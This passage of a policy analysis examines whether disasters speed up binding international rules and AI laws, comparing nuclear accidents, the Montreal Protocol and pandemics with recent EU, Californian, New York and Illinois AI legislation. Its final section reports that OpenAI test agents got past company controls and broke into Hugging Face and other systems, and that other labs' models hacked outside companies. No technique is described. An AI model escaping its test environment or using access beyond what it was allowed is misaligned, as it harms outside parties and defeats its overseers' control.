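| Amended Vienna Convention on liability | September 1997 | 11 years | Make plant operators liable for much larger sums |

Before the Chernobyl accident, two separate treaties covered compensation for nuclear damage, one mainly for Western Europe and one open to all countries. In January 1989 they covered only 142 of the world's 414 nuclear power plants, and none of the Soviet ones. The 1988 protocol linked the two systems, so that victims in a country that belonged to one could claim under the other. It did not oblige the Soviet Union to join either treaty or to pay for Chernobyl. Raising the sums that operators owed took another nine years.

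But the treaties further down the table are also more complex, and complex treaties take longer to draft regardless of cost. The early agreements were also better prepared. Lawyers had done much of the work on the joint protocol between 1972 and 1975, and the IAEA had returned to the subject in 1984, so Chernobyl hastened a project already under way.

The accidents before and after Chernobyl help to separate these explanations. Duties to notify and assist would have cost governments as little in 1967 and 1982 as in 1986, but governments would not make them binding in those earlier years, so low cost was not enough. After Fukushima, governments rejected a short Swiss amendment that was ready for a vote, so a ready text was evidently not enough either when the rule might require expensive changes to old reactors. In 1986 governments had an inexpensive rule, a recent text and an accident whose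 effects they could measure on their own soil. Three accidents are too few to show how much each factor contributed, and Fukushima did far less harm abroad than Chernobyl, which may explain part of the difference.

The omissions in the notification convention are stronger evidence about how the burden of a duty affects whether governments accept it. In a single negotiation, the same governments accepted a duty to report reactor accidents but refused one to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

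### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required governments to restrict a profitable group of chemicals, yet they signed it only 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. Of the treaties in this section, it is the hardest to reconcile with the view that only cheap rules pass quickly.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which required them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFC production.

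In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery that springtime ozone above their station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention about eight weeks earlier, although AI Impacts lists it among the results of the ozone hole. At the meeting where they adopted it, they also asked the UN Environment Programme to continue talks on a protocol about CFCs, with a view to holding a conference in 1987 if possible. Governments adopted the protocol that year. The ozone hole therefore cannot explain why the negotiations took place, though it could have affected how much the negotiators agreed to.

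Participants and historians disagree about whether the Antarctic ozone hole drove the negotiation of the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, argues in "Ozone Diplomacy" (1991) that it did not. Scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, air currents or the solar cycle had caused the hole, and the standard models had not predicted anything like it. The negotiators therefore relied on forecasts of gradual global ozone loss. Researchers who flew aircraft into the hole in August and September 1987 found strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was the cause, but they announced their results two weeks after the signing on 16 September.

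Karen Litfin, a political scientist, argues in "Ozone Discourses" (1994) that the ozone hole mattered even though delegates had agreed to leave it out of the discussion. It showed that ozone could disappear suddenly and without warning, which made a precautionary agreement easier to defend. Her view is compatible with much of Benedick's evidence, since the hole may have alarmed delegates who never mentioned it in meetings, but their silence also makes her view hard to test.

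The ozone hole's effect on later rules is much clearer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, after scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole, governments agreed to eliminate them by 2000.

In 1987 manufacturers of spray cans could already replace CFCs with other propellants, but manufacturers of refrigerators had no commercial replacement. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s and identified several promising compounds. It largely stopped this research around 1980, when American regulation began to look less likely. In 1986 it told officials that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth producing, and it publicly supported an international limit on CFCs. As late as March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request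 from senators to stop making CFCs. The company reversed its position three weeks later, after a new scientific assessment found ozone loss outside Antarctica as well.

DuPont supported a treaty before it had a finished substitute to sell. It had reason to believe that it could develop one, and it feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone and leave foreign competitors unrestricted. The protocol made substitutes profitable by restricting the chemicals they would replace.

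Cost still mattered, but governments compared it with what they expected to gain. American officials calculated that the benefit of avoiding skin cancers would far exceed the cost of replacing CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave poor countries a ten-year delay and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. Opponents of the Swiss amendment on reactors were offered no comparable gain and faced no penalty for rejecting it.

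### SARS and Ebola

Governments had binding rules on infectious disease long before COVID-19. In the 1990s, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO members decided in 1995 to revise the rules but made slow progress for years.

SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials played down the outbreak for months, and travellers carried the virus to more than two dozen countries. It infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800. WHO's members finished revising the International Health Regulations in May 2005, a little over two years after the organisation's global alert about SARS. The revised regulations require countries to report any event that may be an international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

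The WHO regulations are binding law, although some accounts count them as cooperation without a new treaty. Under WHO's constitution, they bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, which is an unusual advantage over treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. As with the nuclear guidelines, governments already had a draft, so they could act fairly quickly after an incident involving secrecy, and the main duty was again to tell others.

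The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016 without leading to a treaty. Critics blamed WHO for declaring an international emergency far too late, and many countries had never built the surveillance systems required by the 2005 International Health Regulations. WHO responded with a new emergency programme and a reserve fund, and countries began inviting outside experts to assess their preparations. The duty to report already existed, so the lack of a treaty is hard to call a failure to legislate. Governments mostly needed to comply with rules they had already accepted, which would have cost poor countries a great deal of money.

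### COVID-19 and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a new treaty. They amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but in late 2026 no country could yet ratify it.

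Governments cannot sign and ratify the WHO pandemic agreement until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens, the viruses and other organisms that cause disease, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In return, they would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. In 2025, negotiators could not agree on how this exchange should work, so they postponed the annex.

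WHO member states missed their first deadline for finalizing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) in May 2026 and moved it back by up to a year. A ninth round of talks ended in Geneva on 13 November with "significant progress" but no agreed text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds will follow in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the target for approval by the World Health Assembly. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025.

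Rich and developing countries disagree about who should have to make a firm promise. Rich countries want companies and researchers to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries reply that nobody could then establish which company had used a sequence or owed anything for it, so they would hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving any resulting vaccine.

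African countries have proposed that the samples and data stay under the control of the country or region they came from. A manufacturer would have to accept the terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Some delegations object that companies can often obtain a sequence elsewhere. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan answered at the November meeting that finding data somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. The objection has some force, because a country cannot demand much in return for information that others give away. But Pakistan is right that countries will share more readily if they can see what they get back.

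In September, negotiators still had not settled basic questions, including what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, writes that some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes. Ramakrishnan works for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. WHO's leadership wants negotiators to move faster, and its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told them in November that they didn't need to design a perfect system for all time. An Ebola epidemic was under way in Congo when he spoke, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), but it had not led to an agreement.

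Governments left the most expensive question until last, as they had after Chernobyl. But after Chernobyl they put each subject in a separate treaty, so the dispute over liability could not delay the duty to report an accident. The Pandemic Agreement makes all its provisions depend on the annex. This delays the easier provisions, but developing countries would have good reason to refuse to separate them from the annex, because rich countries would have less reason to make concessions on vaccines once they had what they wanted from the agreement.

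### Five conditions for a treaty

A writer on AI governance has compared most of these cases and proposed five conditions that make a treaty more likely after a disaster:

- Convening body: an institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing can bring governments together and draft rules.
- Clear attribution: governments know what caused the harm.
- Cross-border harm: the damage directly affects several countries.
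- Aligned politics: the governments that matter have compatible interests.
- Available solutions: a technical or legal response is ready to use.

Some of the scores below are debatable, and the two results of Chernobyl have separate rows because the conditions changed between 1986 and 1994.

| Case | Convening body | Clear attribution | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Available solutions | Result |
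|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Guidelines after 5 to 6 years |
| Chernobyl, emergency rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in 5 months |
| Chernobyl, safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only from about 1991 | Partly | Convention after 8 years |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Yes | Non-binding plan; amendment failed |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not until after signing | Expected | Mostly | Partly | Protocol in 28 months |
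| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding regulations in 26 months |
| Ebola, 2014–16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No treaty |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Not on sharing | Partly | Agreement adopted, not in force |

Every case in the table had a convening body, so the table cannot show that one is necessary. The IAEA plausibly saved time in 1986, because the Soviet Union was already a member and the agency's staff included nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Without it, Cold War rivals would have needed months just to agree on where to meet. But the governments behind the landmine ban walked out of a stalled UN forum and created their own, so determined states can sometimes do without an established body.

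Clear attribution seems less important than the other conditions. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they knew what had caused the ozone hole, because they could rely on a separate, older theory about CFCs. The present deadlock over pandemics has little to do with the dispute about whether the COVID-19 virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory. That dispute damaged relations between China and the United States, but countries would need to share samples and vaccines whatever the origin of the last pandemic.

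Cross-border harm fits the results better. All the binding rules in the table followed harm that crossed borders or that governments expected to cross them. The two accidents with little or no foreign harm produced only advisory documents. Ebola shows that cross-border harm does not always lead to binding rules, particularly when it falls mostly on poor countries.

Aligned politics matches the outcomes most closely, but like the weakened blocking coalition in the American cases, it is easy to find in any success once the outcome is known. The scores for the ozone hole and the Chernobyl emergency rules are at least supported by evidence from before the signing. For the ozone hole, the evidence is DuPont's change of position in 1986, and for Chernobyl, it is the superpowers' agreement on military reactors in August of that year.

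"Available solutions" can mean a ready legal text, which helps governments agree quickly, or a ready technology, which makes the agreement cheaper to comply with. The two don't always occur together. After Fukushima, governments had a finished legal text, but many of them disliked the engineering it might require. In 1987 they had a negotiating process and promising chemicals, but no commercial substitute for the CFCs in refrigerators.

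The author who proposed the five conditions calls them "a rough map" and warns that they overlap. The same author chose the cases, mostly because they are well documented and people in AI governance often mention them. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, who was secretary to the experts drafting the 1994 convention, gives several further examples in the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, including oil pollution agreements after the *Torrey Canyon* tanker accident and a 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives after attacks in 1988 and 1989. These examples have the selection problem described earlier. She writes that a single factor rarely explains a treaty, and that the 1994 convention came more from a wish to prevent accidents than from a reaction to one.

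Governments have also made security treaties without a comparable disaster. They agreed in 1959 to keep military bases out of Antarctica, and in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. They were giving up things that few of them had yet invested in, which is much easier than closing a reactor or replacing an industrial chemical.

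## How AI acquired its first binding rules

By the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. No disaster preceded any of these laws, so binding law does not require a harmful incident. Other AI rules did follow identifiable harm, either the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots or the large number of sexual images that the chatbot Grok produced in January 2026. These rules can be used to test whether harm leads to faster or stricter law.

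### ChatGPT and the European duties

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, so it barely covered models with no fixed use. Researchers and campaign groups, including the Future of Life Institute, pushed for requirements on these general-purpose models, and the member states began drafting provisions on them in late 2021.

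OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later EU member states agreed their negotiating position, which already had a section on general-purpose AI, so ChatGPT can't have created the idea of regulating it, though it did change the result. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of the underlying models. That November France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough for such models, partly to protect their own young AI companies. Negotiators still agreed on binding duties in December. With less public attention on chatbots, the three governments might well have got their way.

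The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Leading developers already did some of this voluntarily. For example, OpenAI asked outside experts to try to make GPT-4 misbehave before its release in March 2023.

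ChatGPT's release counts as a triggering incident because it changed the form in which these norms became law, even though it involved no sudden harm. People could try the technology themselves, and legislators who had thought of general-purpose AI as a minor technical issue now had constituents using it.

One writer on AI regulation counted regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 and found that they rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to one a month afterwards. Press coverage was unusually enthusiastic in the same period, so alarm can't be the whole explanation. But the writer could not establish statistically whether attention caused the new rules or whether rules, coverage and capabilities were all rising together.

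The first governments to act relied on powers they already had. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data 120 days after ChatGPT's release. China's rules on generative AI, which extended its earlier rules on algorithms and synthetic media, took effect 258 days after the release. President Biden's executive order came after 334 days. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU took 373 days to reach a political agreement on the AI Act, but a later Commission cannot revoke the act on its own.

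### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt went much further than the law it eventually passed. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee compliance. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action had campaigned for the bill, and announced their disappointment at its defeat in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, resisted it.

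Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. His stated objection therefore can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 imposed a far lighter burden than SB 1047, which probably mattered more to his decisions.

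By September 2025, Newsom also had a report from experts he had convened after the veto. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025, and Wiener built SB 53 on its recommendations. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three sponsors: Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also backed SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, a newer group.

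The same analysis records a 37 to 0 vote for the bill in the state Senate in May 2025. That vote is not evidence that senators supported the duty to publish safety frameworks, because the Assembly added it later. The Assembly passed the amended bill with seven votes against. Between the two state votes, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which removed the most immediate threat to a Californian statute.

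SB 53 mainly turns a voluntary practice into a duty. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks describing how they would identify and limit severe risks. The legislature acknowledged this in the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), where it called such frameworks an industry best practice but complained that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Under the statute, a large frontier developer must:

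- publish a framework on ten topics, from cybersecurity to the risks of using its own models internally, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new model, which can be part of the document on capabilities and tests that most developers release anyway;
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- make no materially false statement about these risks or about its compliance.

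The law also protects employees who report dangers. These come on top of the duty to report critical safety incidents.

In Abbott and colleagues' terms, obligation rose sharply while precision stayed fairly low, because each company still decides what its framework requires. A developer can even weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The Secure AI Project argued for the bill by calling its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", but this also limits what the law can be expected to achieve.

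Trade groups still opposed it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers, including "highly abstract risks, such as the evasion of human control". Ten months later, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, which weakened the objection.

### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or to replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on much of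 California's text with a few of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. Her public reason for the changes was that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The maximum fines fell by 90%, but New York kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a regulator that California lacks. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the new office can issue rules, and developers fund it through fees. This office may eventually matter more than the size of the fines, since it can fill in details that legislators left vague.

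Illinois moved fastest because it had the most to copy. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) on 3 February 2026. The bill followed California so closely that it proposed an "ILCompute" to match California's planned public computing cluster, "CalCompute". Digital Policy Alert records that in May the Senate put a revised version into SB 315, an unrelated predatory lending bill pending since January 2025. The sponsors announced the new text on 13 May, both chambers had passed it by 29 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, days before the Hugging Face break-in.

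SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds one substantial duty by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor, who may not have a financial interest in the developer, must get access to unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

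The audit was the main point of dispute. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups and small AI companies, called it an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. That objection was weak, since a company with more than $500 million in revenue can presumably afford a lawyer. TechNet, another industry group, made the better objection that auditors have no established national standard for judging AI safety. Scott Wisor of the group Secure AI, who supported the bill, raised a different problem in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). He said that an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a model could pass and still be dangerous.

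Some of the bill's supporters did point to harm. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. These events may have won votes, but they had little influence on the text, nearly all of which came from California. Didech's examples also don't explain the annual audit, which neither a shooting nor a hacked utility obviously calls for. In a statement from Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen presented the bill as a way to act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

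OpenAI fought SB 1047 in 2024, but both OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315. Both companies would have preferred a federal law, but without one they wanted the states to pass the same law. Schweikert reports that Illinois legislators acted at the urging of industry lobbyists who hoped for a "de facto" national standard. The legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

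Three states adopted similar laws in just over nine months, which looks like the start of a norm cascade. But the mechanism differs from the one Finnemore and Sikkink describe, because nobody had to shame Illinois into joining. Large companies prefer one set of rules to several, and a legislature that copies an existing law can expect less opposition.

These laws suggest a second way to overcome a blocking coalition. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, members of Congress abandoned a position they had held for years. California and New York had no such shock, and the sponsors instead scaled back their bills until enough opponents would accept them. This method works without an incident, but the resulting laws mostly require what the companies were already willing to do.

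### California's chatbot law

In February 2024 a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in the California legislature in January 2025, and the boy's mother campaigned for it. In late August the parents of a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died in April sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. The legislature passed the bill about two weeks later, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, almost twenty months after the first death and just under a year after the first lawsuit.

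SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that the chatbot is not human whenever a reasonable person might be misled. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

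Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The frontier laws give the public no such right.

Here too, the law partly codified existing practice. In October 2024, when the first lawsuit became public, Character.AI had announced crisis referrals and reminders about time spent on its service. The first death came before the bill, and its effect on the campaign is well documented, since the boy's mother was one of the bill's best-known advocates. The second death cannot have caused the bill's introduction, but the lawsuit over it drew attention to the issue just before the final votes.

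On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill on the same subject. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The technology industry lobbied hard against it. Newsom said he shared the bill's aim but feared such broad restrictions would amount to a ban on minors' use of these products.

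### The Grok images

In early January 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly in the same thread as the original picture. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) cites analyses that put the peak at more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The victims included celebrities, private citizens and children.

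Governments with existing powers responded first, as they had after the release of ChatGPT. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The EU opened proceedings against X under its law on online platforms, and the British regulator Ofcom began an investigation. No US federal agency had officially responded by the end of the month.

The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent on 13 January, within about two weeks of the first reports. The bill would let people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly made or shared them without consent, or who requested and received them. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) gives the damages as $150,000, or $250,000 if the images are connected with assault, stalking or harassment. Courts could add punitive damages.

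The Senate could act so quickly because it had passed a version of the same bill in 2024. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, an advocacy group, had worked with victims and members of Congress on the draft. In May 2025, shortly before the sponsors reintroduced the bill, the group's founder predicted that the Senate would pass it "very quickly" and the House a few months later, according to Axios (2025). The Senate then took no action on it for nearly eight months, until the Grok images. The incident evidently affected the timing, but the proposal and the Senate's support for it already existed.

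The House had still not voted on the bill by early December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared, though no prominent member seems to oppose it. Speaker Mike Johnson told The Independent that he was "certainly in favor of it". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its lead sponsor in the House, blamed the Judiciary Committee for the delay, according to the Riverfront Times, while Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* blames the Speaker, who controls which bills come to a vote. If the House does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

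Even if the bill passes, it will do little to the company whose product made the images. Representative Laurel Lee, its Republican co-lead, said "It is not a cause of action against a tech company", as quoted in Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026). An earlier federal law, the Take It Down Act, did put a duty on companies. The act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* records a House vote of 409 to 2, months before the Grok images existed.

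The EU went further than Congress by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The ban is part of a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July, less than seven months after the scandal. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, mainly to simplify the act and postpone some of its duties, and the ban was added later.

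### Speed, scope and penalties

| Rule | Preceding event | Time taken | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose duties | Release of ChatGPT | 20 months from release to entry into force | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Veto of SB 1047 | 12 months from veto to signature | Frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
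| RAISE Act | No single event | 9 months from introduction to first signature | Frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | Laws in two other states | 5 months from first draft to signature | Frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 243 | Deaths of teenagers | 20 months from first death to signature | Operators of companion chatbots | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
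| EU image ban | Grok images | Under 7 months to entry into force | Providers and users of such systems | 7% of turnover or €35 million, as for other prohibited practices |
| DEFIANCE Act | Grok images | Under 2 weeks in the Senate, no law after 11 months | People who make, share or solicit the images | $250,000, plus possible punitive damages |

The starting points in the table differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. SB 53 and SB 243 allow a fairer comparison because they went through the California legislature in the same session. Legislators introduced both in January 2025, and Newsom signed them two weeks apart, although grieving parents testified for SB 243 and SB 53 had the support of a report by academics. The legislative calendar probably set the dates of both, because California's legislature finishes its work in mid-September and the governor then has about a month to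 sign or veto bills. These two cases give no sign that an incident speeds up a bill's passage, though an incident could still decide which bills survive to September.

The rules that followed harm each deal with one kind of product or image, whereas the frontier laws cover risks ranging from biological weapons to loss of control. But the American frontier laws apply to only a handful of companies, while SB 243 applies to operators of any size.

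Penalties show no consistent pattern. SB 243's $1,000 is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but a chatbot with many thousands of young users could violate SB 243 many thousands of times, and injured users can sue without waiting for the attorney general. The largest difference is between Europe and America. A European fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

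### Harm to children or low cost

Keck and Sikkink claim that norms spread well when they forbid bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially harm with a short causal chain. Both cases had vulnerable victims, but neither fits the rest of the claim neatly. The teenagers' deaths were bodily harm, but the companies disputed the causal chain, and no court had ruled on it when Newsom signed SB 243. With Grok, the chain was very short, since a user typed a request and the image appeared, but those images violated people's dignity and privacy and mostly did not injure their bodies.

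Some independent evidence suggests that such victims matter. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, but his adviser David Sacks stressed that the administration would not target laws on children's online safety (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sacks made no similar promise about laws on catastrophic risk. Mondaq likewise finds Congress more inclined to pass narrow bills on particular harms than a comprehensive AI law.

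A less flattering explanation is that legislators pass whatever costs the industry little. Four Californian bills that reached Newsom's desk allow a rough comparison:

| | Lighter burden on companies | Heavier burden on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable young victims | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |
| Mostly future harm | SB 53: signed | SB 1047: vetoed |

Newsom signed the two lighter bills and vetoed the two heavier ones, whether or not there were victims. Four decisions by one governor, whose state has an unusually large AI industry, are a small sample, and "lighter" and "heavier" are judgements. But the industry made the same judgements before he decided, since it opposed the two vetoed bills much more fiercely. The deaths may also have had an effect that the table doesn't show, if no chatbot bill would have reached him in 2025 without them.

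Neither explanation fits the DEFIANCE Act well. The harm it addresses has sympathetic victims and a very short causal chain, the bill would cost AI companies almost nothing, and the Senate has passed it twice, but it is still not law. House leaders have to schedule a vote, and general approval gives them little reason to do so when they are busy.

The EU's ban is the best evidence that visible harm can produce a strong rule, because it binds companies directly and carries the AI Act's heaviest fines. However, most AI companies lost nothing by it because they already refused to generate the images it prohibits, and the few that allowed them had little public sympathy in January 2026. The ban was also easier to pass than the DEFIANCE Act. European legislators were already amending the AI Act and had an urgent reason to finish, so supporters only had to add the ban to a law that was going to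 pass anyway.

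## What the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has changed in law

The break-in at Hugging Face gave legislators a concrete failure to address, which the sponsors of the state frontier AI laws had lacked. By early December 2026, governments had responded with investigations, a voluntary accord and many bills, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

### How the break-in became known

In July OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. Some of the agents got past the company's controls and entered outside systems, including Hugging Face's, between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026,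 *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Reuters later reported that the intruders had also reached a client of Modal, another technology company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Because the victim spoke first, OpenAI could not choose when the public found out. The break-in therefore meets Birkland's simultaneity requirement.

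Other companies soon reported similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, and blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Meta and Google also made disclosures, and a case in Australia involved a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On O'Donovan's account of policy windows, such a series may matter more than the first break-in. Nobody can therefore safely attribute a law passed in 2027 to the Hugging Face break-in alone.

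### Responses by legal force

The companies acted first. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). After another agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These pauses probably reduced the immediate risk faster than a statute could have, but each company decides when its pause ends.

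On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no legal duty. A regulator could conceivably treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, which federal law forbids, but enforcing a safety rule this way would be slow and uncertain.

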